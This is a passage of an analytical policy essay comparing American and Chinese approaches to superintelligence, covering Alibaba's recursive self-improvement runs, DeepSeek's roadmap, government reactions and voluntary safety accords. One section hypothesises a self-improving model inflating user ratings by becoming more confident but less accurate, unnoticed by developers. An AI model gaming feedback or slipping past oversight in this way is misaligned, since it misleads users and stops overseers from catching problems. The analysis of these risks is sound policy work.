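| Self-iteration | Surpassing humans | Learns from raw data about the physical world and improves its own training |

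The first stage was already over in 2025, when models were reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Wu placed the industry in the second. He considers coding the most important skill at this stage, because an agent that can write its own programs isn't limited to existing tools. His claim that such agents could in theory solve "infinitely complex problems" is an exaggeration, since writing code doesn't supply missing facts or a way to check the answer.

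Wu's third stage has two requirements, and the first is raw data. He argues that today's models learn about the physical world mainly from people's summaries of it. His example is a car company that plans next year's model from customer surveys and meetings. He says an AI with all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a much better car. This is only partly convincing, because data from existing cars can show which parts fail and which features drivers ignore, but not whether people would want something nobody has sold yet.

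The second requirement is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data into it and upgrade their own architecture, which amounts to recursive self-improvement. They would also keep learning while in use, with each interaction adjusting them slightly. Wu expects an early form of superintelligence to emerge after countless rounds of this learning.

People are most likely to lose control in this third stage. An agent in the second stage can do serious damage, but a person sets its goal and its developer can withdraw or retrain it. In the third stage, the system also influences what counts as an improvement. If it learns from users' ratings, and users rate confident answers highly, it might generate training data that makes the next version more confident, whether or not it is more accurate. The ratings would keep rising, and the developer might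 not notice the problem until many versions later. Continuous learning also makes safety tests less useful, because their results apply only to the version tested.

Wu did not discuss any of this. He said of life alongside superintelligence, "We are optimistic about the future," and compared it to a programmer who gives one instruction in the evening and finds a finished system in the morning.

### Money, electricity and open models

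Wu's commitments were much closer to Alibaba's existing business. In February 2025 the company had announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025). Wu now promised to spend more but did not say how much, according to zhangxinyue's *Alibaba Ramps Up AI Investment, Sees AGI as Starting Point* (2025). He also expected the energy consumption of Alibaba Cloud's data centers to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26 percent a year.

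He wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of the AI era. Google gives Android to phone makers and earns money from the services around it. Alibaba would similarly give away models and sell the computing power to run them. Open models would reach developers everywhere, but they would also make loss of control harder to reverse because Alibaba cannot recall a model that someone has downloaded. This is a much greater concern for a system that can improve itself than for a translation tool.

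Wu also predicted that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms would survive worldwide. Open models partly address Li Qiang's complaint about monopoly, but if the world rented its computing from so few companies, the result would look a lot like the "exclusive game" Li had warned about two months earlier.

### What had followed by late 2026

Alibaba's spending has been well above the original plan, which averaged less than 32 billion yuan a quarter. In the second quarter of 2026 its capital expenditure was about 67.7 billion yuan, 75 percent more than a year earlier, according to *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew by 45 percent to about 48.4 billion yuan.

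At the next Apsara Conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032, over twice the planned capacity of the seven Stargate sites. Wu had given no energy figure for 2022, so it is unclear whether the new target exceeds the tenfold increase or restates it. Shortages of data center equipment were already limiting how fast Alibaba could build, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026).

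Alibaba's newest model, Qwen 4, was in training. Later versions were due to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns), compared with 2.4 trillion in Qwen3.8-Max, its strongest model at the time. The company had also released more than 460 open models, with over 3 billion downloads, according to *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026).

The most relevant news was that Alibaba had started on the third stage. Qwen3.8-Max worked on its own training for more than a month, in a process that 锌产业's *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻* (2026) describes step by step:

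1. The model searched internal test logs and user feedback for its own weaknesses.
2. It built a pipeline to generate training data aimed at those weaknesses.
3. It designed experiments, ran them and diagnosed the errors.
4. It tried the data on small models first, and only data that helped there went into training the full model.

The model completed 33 useful rounds, and 李 reports that people took no part in them. Its score on an index of model ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. Alibaba's announcement, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026), attributes the gain partly to other training techniques, so the five points don't measure self-improvement alone.

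In a separate experiment, the model spent over 60 hours redesigning part of a chip and reduced its area by 42 percent without losing performance. It also adapted the software that runs a smaller Qwen model to an Alibaba chip it had never encountered, and nearly doubled the work each copy could do. Alibaba therefore has AI improving its training data, its chips and the software that connects them.

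This is real recursive self-improvement, but it isn't a runaway process, which would require each new version to be noticeably better than the last at making further improvements. A five-point rise doesn't show that. The small-model trials are a sensible check on bad data, but they test whether the data raises performance, not whether it makes the model safer.

### A change of ambition or a sales pitch

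In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), the technology writer Afra Wang calls the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. Chinese executives usually talked about practical products, and had been especially careful since 2020. That year Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly challenged China's financial regulators, and the authorities then stopped the stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Wang thinks the success of DeepSeek, a small AI company also based in Hangzhou, gave Chinese companies the confidence to describe grand futures again.

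ABS News Service's *China’s Lesson for the Artificial Super Intelligence Overtakes AI* (2025) reprinted a South China Morning Post analysis that similarly described the speech as a strategic upgrade for Alibaba and a sign of wider competition. Alibaba owns the Post, as the article discloses, so this is weaker support than Wang's.

Much evidence also supports the commercial reading. Nearly everything Wu predicted would require more cloud computing, and Alibaba Cloud had 35.8 percent of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025, more than its next three competitors combined. KrASIA wrote that the speech showed AI and cloud services to be inseparable, and noted that the roadmap resembles an earlier Google DeepMind scale of AI abilities. Investors responded well, and Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9 percent during the day, to their highest level in almost four years. The research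 company Forrester treated superintelligence as a possibly distant goal and focused on Alibaba's "practical approach" to the cloud.

Wu's 2026 keynote fits the commercial reading even better. He predicted that machines would do 1,000 times as much thinking as people and that thinking would become a commodity like electricity, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold*. 北京商报 contrasts this with his talk of superintelligence a year earlier. *阿里的蒸汽机时代* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site TMTPost, suggests that Wu had found a new measure of business volume, similar to the total value of goods sold on its shopping sites that Alibaba once used.

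But the company had not dropped the goal. It still presented recursive self-improvement as the route to superintelligence, and according to 李, it described the larger Qwen models as a move "towards ASI". I think the commercial motive explains the timing and style of the speeches, but it doesn't make the ambition fake, since a company that sells computing power has good reason to want ever more capable models. The data centers would pay off without superintelligence, so the spending on them doesn't show whether Alibaba is pursuing it. The self-improvement runs are better evidence, and they make it reasonable to call Alibaba's program an early private attempt to build superintelligence, much like those American companies have declared.

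### DeepSeek, Zhipu, Tencent and others

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently has a similar roadmap. A leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, dated 20 May 2026, describes a path from today's agents to continual learning (a model that keeps learning after its initial training), then to a "singularity" when models improve themselves, and finally to robots. Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) warns that DeepSeek has not confirmed the text, that software transcribed and edited it, and that it doesn't distinguish between speakers. An institution involved in the investment reportedly verified the transcript, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

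If the transcript is accurate, Liang disagrees with Wu, who thinks AI needs direct access to the physical world before it can surpass people. Liang would leave robots until after self-improvement, which could lead to superintelligence sooner because a model can rewrite software much faster than anyone can build and test machines.

Liang also talks at length about "restraint", but he means restraint in making money, not in what the models can do. DeepSeek would charge moderate prices and keep even its strongest models open, and Liang thinks this makes the company more likely to achieve AGI.

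DeepSeek's public conduct is consistent with these priorities. In a June 2026 recruitment drive, the company announced that "Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI" and aimed to at least double every department (Hale, 2026). In September, DeepSeek engineer Shengyu Liu said he expected AI to match his coding ability within months (Yicai Global, *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year*).

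Chinese readers also hailed a DeepSeek paper that month as the company's "first battle" in recursive self-improvement. *梁文锋为什么先修操场，而不是先卖门票* (2026), another TMTPost commentary, was more cautious. It proposed calling a system automation if people give it the path to follow, and AGI if they give it only a standard to meet and it finds its own path. Alibaba's month-long run partly meets this test for AGI because the model chose its own experiments, though only within the narrow job of improving itself.

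Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), considers recursive self-improvement a critical route to AGI but says it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*. Wu did not mention this concern in his speech. Tang still regards the route as necessary, so his position is closer to managing risks than to refusing to build.

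There is less evidence about Tencent, which owns WeChat. KrASIA describes it as applying AI to its existing businesses first. Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) reports that Tencent joined a panel in January 2026 with Alibaba, Zhipu and the developer of the Kimi models, where industry figures put China's chance of taking the lead in AI at no more than 20 percent. That forecast is about competition with America and doesn't show that Tencent wants to build superintelligence.

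Interest in self-improving AI extends beyond these companies. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). A year after Wang described Chinese technologists as practical people with little faith in AGI, her description already seemed out of date.

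### How Beijing responded

On 7 November 2025, six weeks after the Hangzhou speech, Wu again described three stages that end in superintelligence, this time to a more official audience at the World Internet Conference, a state-backed event in Wuzhen. But the text of this speech, *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), is noticeably more restrained. Wu said that surpassing humans "remains far in the future", did not mention the singularity, and spent several paragraphs on how AI could help groups such as elderly and disabled people.

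Wu also presented the roadmap as a contribution to the "AI+" policy, which the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and society by 2035. The policy's aims are more modest and don't include superintelligence. Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy whom Afra Wang quotes, points out that the State Council didn't cite AGI in it as the driver of these changes and gave relatively little attention to frontier AI.

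Officials have kept appearing alongside the companies since then. Hangzhou's government is a partner in the Apsara Conference, including the 2026 conference, where Alibaba announced its self-improvement runs. A deputy director of the State Information Center, a government research body, opened Alibaba Cloud's forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026. *阿里云WAIC论坛*, by 赵, reports that the speech was about agents and how much AI China uses each day. Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Luo made her prediction about self-evolution at the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum, to a room full of "major policymakers and investors".

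The Chinese press has covered the subject freely. In August 2025, Huanqiu, the website of the state-run Global Times, was already reporting Alibaba's AI spending without criticism in 李's *吴泳铭:投入建设AI+云科技平台和大消费平台,阿里未来三年再创业*. The capital's official news portal carried the 北京商报 article, which mentions Wu's superintelligence roadmap. Its one skeptic, the think tank founder Wang Chao, doubts that Alibaba can manage models, chips and data centers at once, but doesn't ask whether anyone should build superintelligence. Yicai Global's August 2026 column *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses the obstacles to superintelligence as an ordinary business topic.

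None of this coverage mentions an official rebuke or endorsement of Wu's goal. An official comment may have appeared somewhere less prominent, but a serious reprimand of a company as large as Alibaba would probably have made the news.

Beijing's silence is more significant than most governments' would be, because Chinese regulators have acted against Alibaba before, halting the listing of its affiliate Ant after a single speech. They later fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion and shut down much of the private tutoring industry. Alibaba's managers know this history, and are unlikely to have repeated the superintelligence message at a state-backed conference, and then run the experiments, if they had expected regulators to object. Beijing therefore appears to tolerate both the message and the research.

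Beijing's tolerance doesn't mean it approves of the goal. Officials may regard superintelligence as marketing, or may just want the data centers, chips and cheap models that come with it. They could also change their minds quickly. Regulators let Ant prepare its listing for months and stopped it days before trading began, so Alibaba can't take a year without objections as a promise that none will come. In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned about AI escaping human control, which at least shows that the subject had reached the Party's publications.

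Alibaba is at the first step of the scale, open pursuit, and Beijing's response to the roadmap is at the second, silence. That silence counts against the idea that Beijing considers the pursuit illegitimate. If it did, it could easily have objected to Alibaba's plans, since the company is subject to Chinese law and announced them at a conference that a Chinese city government helps to host.

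## The two plans side by side, and each government's words against its conduct

Chinese officials called AI a public good in the same year that a Chinese company announced a route to superintelligence, and Beijing did not disavow either message. Washington described a race but did not say what would count as winning it. So although the two plans of July 2025 differ on almost every subject they both cover, they may be a poor guide to what either government wants.

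| Subject | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance | Joint development and governance for everyone's benefit |
| Open models | Help American ones become world standards | Build open-source communities across borders |
| Infrastructure | Faster permits, federal land, more power, chip factories at home | Clean power, networks and computing, with help for poorer countries |
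| Standards | Spread American standards and counter Chinese influence | Agree on standards through existing international bodies |
| Exports | Full packages for allies, tighter chip controls against adversaries | Fewer technology barriers, and events to match buyers with suppliers |
| Safety testing | Named agencies test for named dangers | Countries build a testing system and recognize each other's results |
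| International bodies | Use them to argue for American approaches | Make the UN the main channel |
| Most advanced systems | America must have them; no limit on their abilities | Countries explore them together; no limit on their abilities |

The two plans contrast partly because they are different kinds of document. The American plan assigns work to federal agencies, while the Chinese plan is an appeal to other countries. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* therefore treats the Chinese plan more as a sign of where policy is heading than as a set of instructions. The closer Chinese equivalents of the American plan are the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 and the five-year plan of March 2026, which set out instructions for Chinese officials.

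The plans differ most over who may have the technology. In the American plan, the United States offers it to countries that join an alliance and expects them to copy its export controls. The title of Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) sums up that offer well. The Chinese plan excludes no country. The plans also differ on the environment. The American signatories reject "radical climate dogma" and want climate change removed from the government's guidance on AI risk, while one of the Chinese plan's 13 actions is about saving energy and water.

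### Where the plans overlap

*The AI Action Plans* finds that the two governments have converged on three policies. Both want their own industries to adopt AI quickly, both promote exports and open models, and both try to manage risks without holding back development.

The American and Chinese plans both call for using AI in manufacturing, health care and agriculture, and both followed changes in policy. President Biden's officials had concentrated on the most powerful models, partly because they thought AI might soon start improving itself rapidly. Trump's plan puts more weight on adoption and calls for a "try-first" culture. China had spent several years tightening control over its technology companies, then loosened some of that control to revive growth.

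The American plan is less cautious than the Chinese one on open models. It praises them without discussing any risks and lets developers decide whether to release a model, whereas the Chinese plan asks for safety guidelines. Both governments also want models to reflect their politics. The US government would buy only from developers whose models meet its test of neutrality, and the Chinese government vets models for "core socialist values" before release.

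Both governments even use the word "sovereignty". Respect for national sovereignty is one of the Chinese plan's principles, and China uses the word to support UN talks among equal states. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected global governance in the name of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States uses the word to sell AI systems that a country can run for itself.

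### What word counts can and can't show

A count of the full English texts, including the American cover and footnotes, gives these totals:

| Word | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 9 | 0 |
| Dominance | 8 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 0 | 10 |
| Safety | 1 | 11 |

Two of the eight American uses of "dominance" are in the name of an energy council, and the only use of "safety" is in "safety-critical". The Chinese text is several times shorter, so the difference in tone is greater than it appears from the totals.

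But the count for "safety" is a misleading guide to the plans' substance. The American plan names the agencies that should test models and the dangers they should test for, while the Chinese plan calls for "timely risk assessment" without assigning the job to anyone. *The AI Action Plans* judges the American approach to the most advanced models to be the more detailed, although the American plan never uses the phrase "AI safety" and refers instead to "control", "robustness" and "national security risks". The Chinese total also depends partly on translators, since *anquan* can mean either safety or security.

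Counts also miss what the drafters left unsaid. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* finds only three substantive references to China in the American plan, though China is clearly the main competitor. Chinese leaders often speak to their own officials in much more competitive terms, which a count of one diplomatic text can't show.

### Three readings of China's aims

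The best-known case against the idea of a shared race is *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. They argue that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon, and that its top leaders want economic growth from wide use of AI and have not made AGI a national target. On this account, American companies are racing each other to AGI, and they point to a Chinese rival when they want cheap energy, access to copyrighted data or protection from state regulation.

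Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the history. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's comments on the future Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

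The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent confirmation, but other analysts have reached similar conclusions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its goals in five years' time. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks wide adoption suits China because it has a large industrial base, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers. *China's AI Strategy*, from AEI, a conservative American think tank with no obvious interest in playing down Chinese competition, also describes a race to embed AI throughout the economy rather than a race for AGI.

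Johnson (2025) takes the opposite position in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. The evidence starts with a 2017 national plan that made general AI a subject for research. In 2020 Beijing's city government backed a new institute for general AI, and its 2023 policy called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai and other places followed with their own programs. Johnson mainly argues that adoption and breakthroughs support each other. Companies that sell ordinary AI products earn money and political approval, which support research on more general systems. A government that constantly talks about using AI in factories and hospitals could therefore still be pursuing AGI.

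That is a good reply to the claim that Beijing's interest in adoption proves it doesn't care about AGI. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because nearly any AI policy would fit it. Some of the local evidence is also weak. One competition in Inner Mongolia attracted more than 120 companies and came with a center for combining AI with industry. Since the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, the organizers may have wanted only useful software.

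A different explanation is that both countries are competing, mostly for productivity and foreign customers, and address different audiences. *The AI Action Plans* gives this explanation and argues that Beijing presents itself as a champion of multilateralism in direct opposition to American export controls. The Australian Institute of International Affairs thinks China's language probably mixes sincere belief with diplomatic strategy. The technology policy writer Charles Mok summarized the idea in his title, *The US Aims to Win the AI Race, But China Wants to Win Friends First* (Mok, 2025).

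As leader and follower in AI, America and China also have different reasons to talk as they do. Other states can cut China off from advanced chips, so it has an obvious interest in opposing such restrictions. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017 as leaders' view of China's technological position changed. If that pattern holds, China's language may harden or soften as the gap with America changes.

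### What Xi told the Politburo

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI in April 2025, its first since 2018. Supporters of every reading can quote from the official summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In it, Xi said China must "win superiority" in AI. He wanted China to make breakthroughs in basic theory and to control its own advanced chips and software. The headline stresses self-reliance and applications. Near the end, Xi said AI can be an international public good and promised to help developing countries.

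The Chinese leadership was talking about competition three months before the Shanghai plan, which left it out. But Xi also spoke of sharing in front of his most senior colleagues, which makes that language harder to dismiss as invented for foreigners. This evidence is limited, because state media published the summary and foreign governments were bound to read it.

The summary doesn't mention AGI. Johnson still sees a tacit endorsement of it, mainly because the speech came soon after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model. The choice of Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the session, is a better clue. According to Qian in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. His selection shows that people interested in AGI can reach the Party's top leaders,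 but not that they have persuaded any of them.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

China's AI Plus policy aims to put AI into 90 percent of the economy by 2030. In *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, Singer (2025) expects China to miss that target. The policy never mentions AGI, as Transformer points out, but Johnson still counts its plans for AI agents, scientific models and "AI-native" companies as steps toward AGI. By that standard, America's Action Plan would also be an AGI program, because it calls for automated laboratories and AI in science.

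The five-year plan is better evidence for Johnson's side, and it came out after Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote their article. In a passage Qian quotes, the government promises to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The usual doubt about translation is weaker here because the next sentence of the plan deals separately with general-purpose large models, so the drafters evidently meant something else by AGI.

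In Euclera's English translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan*, a second, less noticed passage on brain science includes a plan to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is stronger than "explore", but this is one clause in a list of research aims that also includes organ manufacturing, a deep-sea space station and reusable rockets, and it has no date or budget.

Readers disagree about the plan's tone. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) stresses its promise of "extraordinary measures". In Euclera's translation, what appears to be the same promise applies to chips, machine tools, basic software and other industrial weak points, and AI comes in the next section. Better chips would help AI, but the emergency language is about dependence on foreign suppliers. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls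 the tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models by then.

Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits these documents well ("AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI will soon transform everything). Exploring paths to AGI is a research interest, whereas racing to build it would involve a deadline, a budget and someone in charge.

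### Chips and computing power

Spending and chip policy reveal more than vocabulary because a government has to choose between its goals when it sets them. Beijing has pressed China's best laboratories to use Chinese chips, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), whereas a government in a hurry to reach AGI would want them to use the fastest chips they could buy. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* reports that DeepSeek delayed a model after struggling to replace Nvidia chips with Huawei's. When Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it and alleged that it might contain tracking and remote shutdown features.

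Beijing was therefore willing to slow down its leading companies to make the country less dependent on America. This is strong evidence against a sprint to AGI, but it is compatible with a longer contest in which a secure supply of chips in 2035 matters more than a better model this year.

The five-year plan would also create a national computing network, with a platform to monitor computing power and direct it to users. Transformer reports no concerted government effort to centralize computing, which a state project to build AGI would probably need. The network is consistent with that report, because sharing capacity among scattered data centers suits serving many customers, while training one very large model usually requires a huge number of chips working closely together. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, explains the interest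 in efficiency as a response to American chip controls. The platform could still make it easier for Beijing to take over computing power later.

The funding gap between American and Chinese AI companies is large. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies most openly committed to AGI, had raised around $2 billion by the time of the Transformer article, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alibaba's original three-year spending plan was about a tenth of the four-year goal that Stargate's partners announced, though neither figure measures spending on AGI. Companies with fewer chips also have a reason to favor other routes to AGI. Many Chinese scientists think AGI will need robots that learn from the physical world, and Qian points out that this theory suits a country with many factories and a shortage of chips.

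China has also begun to restrict access to its own technology. The export controls on AI that Beijing drafted in October 2026 are hard to reconcile with the July plan's call to remove technology barriers. Preventing misuse could justify some controls, and the plan allowed for them by promising to share only "non-sensitive" resources. But the controls would let China decide which foreigners may have a technology, which it criticizes the United States for doing.

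### Chinese companies are a separate case

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim about the Chinese government has held up better than their claim that only American companies are in the race. Alibaba announced its roadmap ten days after they published their article. A year later the company had a model improving its own training, and DeepSeek was telling recruits that AGI was near.

Chinese laboratories may also do such work without announcing it. Qian describes a system at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, that found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. The laboratory's researchers presented this as support for AI Plus and did not use the term "recursive self-improvement". In February 2026 MiniMax, a company reputed to care only about products, said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

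Qian doesn't think these laboratories are hiding anything. Automating research is useful whether or not a company believes in AGI, and researchers describe their work in terms that please their funders. A search for "AGI" in Chinese documents can therefore miss the most relevant projects. It can also return industrial competitions that have little to do with AGI.

ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* reaches a similar split through a dialogue between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic." Its verdict, quoted in the online guide *Comprehensive up-to-date resources*, is that the Skeptic has the stronger case, especially on government policy. The piece also criticizes the question for treating China as a single actor.

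### Is Washington racing to AGI?

American conduct has been less consistent than the talk of dominance. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Some of its officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. If all three beliefs were true, denying China chips would be worth almost any commercial cost.

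Several of Trump's advisers reject the first belief. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, while he was the White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. This explains why an administration that promised to close loopholes in its chip controls also let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. The sale makes sense if the race is for market share, but if the race were to superintelligence, it would give a rival the means to win.

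Spending supports this reading too. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Even with the Genesis Mission added, that is small beside the hundreds of billions American companies are spending on data centers. The people trying to build AGI in the United States mostly work for those companies, and the government helps them without directing them.

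The government still takes an interest in frontier AI. The Action Plan directs intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security, so some officials were at least preparing in case a rival got ahead.

### The June 2026 order

The race with China also affected how Washington handled safety. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software, and the Treasury secretary warned bank executives about it at an urgent meeting. Officials drafted an order on reviewing such models. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but canceled the ceremony. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and everyone else and that nothing he did should "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

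He signed a version 12 days later. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a review in several steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how capable a model is at cyberattack and defense.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
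4. The developer and the government choose partners, such as operators of power or water systems, who can use the model early to strengthen their defenses.

Developers can decline to take part. The order states that this part of it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the system. On 9 September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) was still asking Trump to publish it, so outsiders couldn't yet judge how it worked.

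It's unclear how much the canceled version differed from the one Trump signed, and the delay was short. The episode still supports part of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument. Trump hesitated over a voluntary security review because of China, even though the review would warn the government early about abilities a rival might use. The episode also shows the limits of race rhetoric, because a specific danger to banks and infrastructure led him to sign the order anyway.

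### The September 2026 accord

Six companies went further in the accord they signed at the White House on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the dates they agreed on:

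| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own that watches over model safety | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| A published timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

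The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. This is a change from the Action Plan of July 2025, whose signatories worried mainly about unreliable software and people misusing AI. By December 2026 the White House was asking companies to watch for models that act outside their instructions, which is a modest form of concern about loss of control.

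The promises are weak. They are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are internal, so a company could meet the January deadline with low standards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Hiring an auditor by the end of the year will show that a company kept its word, but responding to a problem the auditor finds in a valuable model would be a harder test.

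### Evidence that would settle the argument

The record so far fits a race for AGI between the two governments badly. It fits competition over markets, productivity and self-reliance much better, with companies in both countries pursuing AGI under governments that help or tolerate them. Future conduct could change that judgment about China, and some signs would be more informative than others:

| Evidence | If Beijing is racing to AGI | If Beijing mainly wants wide use | Record so far |
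|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state gathers the best chips for one project | Many companies and agencies share capacity | A planned national network, and no known central project |
| Foreign chips | Laboratories may buy the fastest available | Self-reliance can come before speed | Pressure to use Chinese chips |
| Targets | AGI has a budget and a deadline | Adoption has targets | 90 percent adoption by 2030, and a promise to "explore" AGI |
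| Open models | The strongest models become secret | Companies keep releasing them | Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to favor open release |

A secret project would leave few traces in policy documents, so the lack of a public program isn't conclusive. But researchers can track the construction of very large data centers by satellite, as they have with Stargate, and an unexplained site of that size would be a serious reason to reconsider.

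None of these signs can show whether China's talk of cooperation is sincere, because a country can seek both wide use of AI at home and influence abroad. The useful evidence is what Beijing does when cooperation would put China at a disadvantage. For example, it could keep supporting open models after they had helped a foreign competitor overtake Alibaba, or accept international inspections of its laboratories. The equivalent test for Washington is whether it would slow an American company for safety reasons when officials believed China was close behind.

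The language may matter even if it describes neither government's aims accurately. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the American plan came out. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it is plausible that officials who believe a rival is racing have a reason to resist limits, and that their resistance gives the rival's officials the same reason. Trump's canceled signing is an American example.

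## Do Washington or Beijing reject the pursuit of superintelligence?

In September 2026 the heads of two leading American AI companies, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, wanted the United States to coordinate a slowdown in AI development with China. A former Anthropic researcher had warned in a widely shared post that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that Altman thought the two leaders could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

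Neither government took up the idea. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only control the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of sound global governance.

A coordinated slowdown would have been step four on the scale (restraint if others also hold back). The refusals don't prove that either government wants superintelligence, because the executives were asking for slower development of AI in general and neither government had made the other a formal offer. But a government that thought nobody should build superintelligence would have had strong reason to welcome a delay.

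### What Washington objects to

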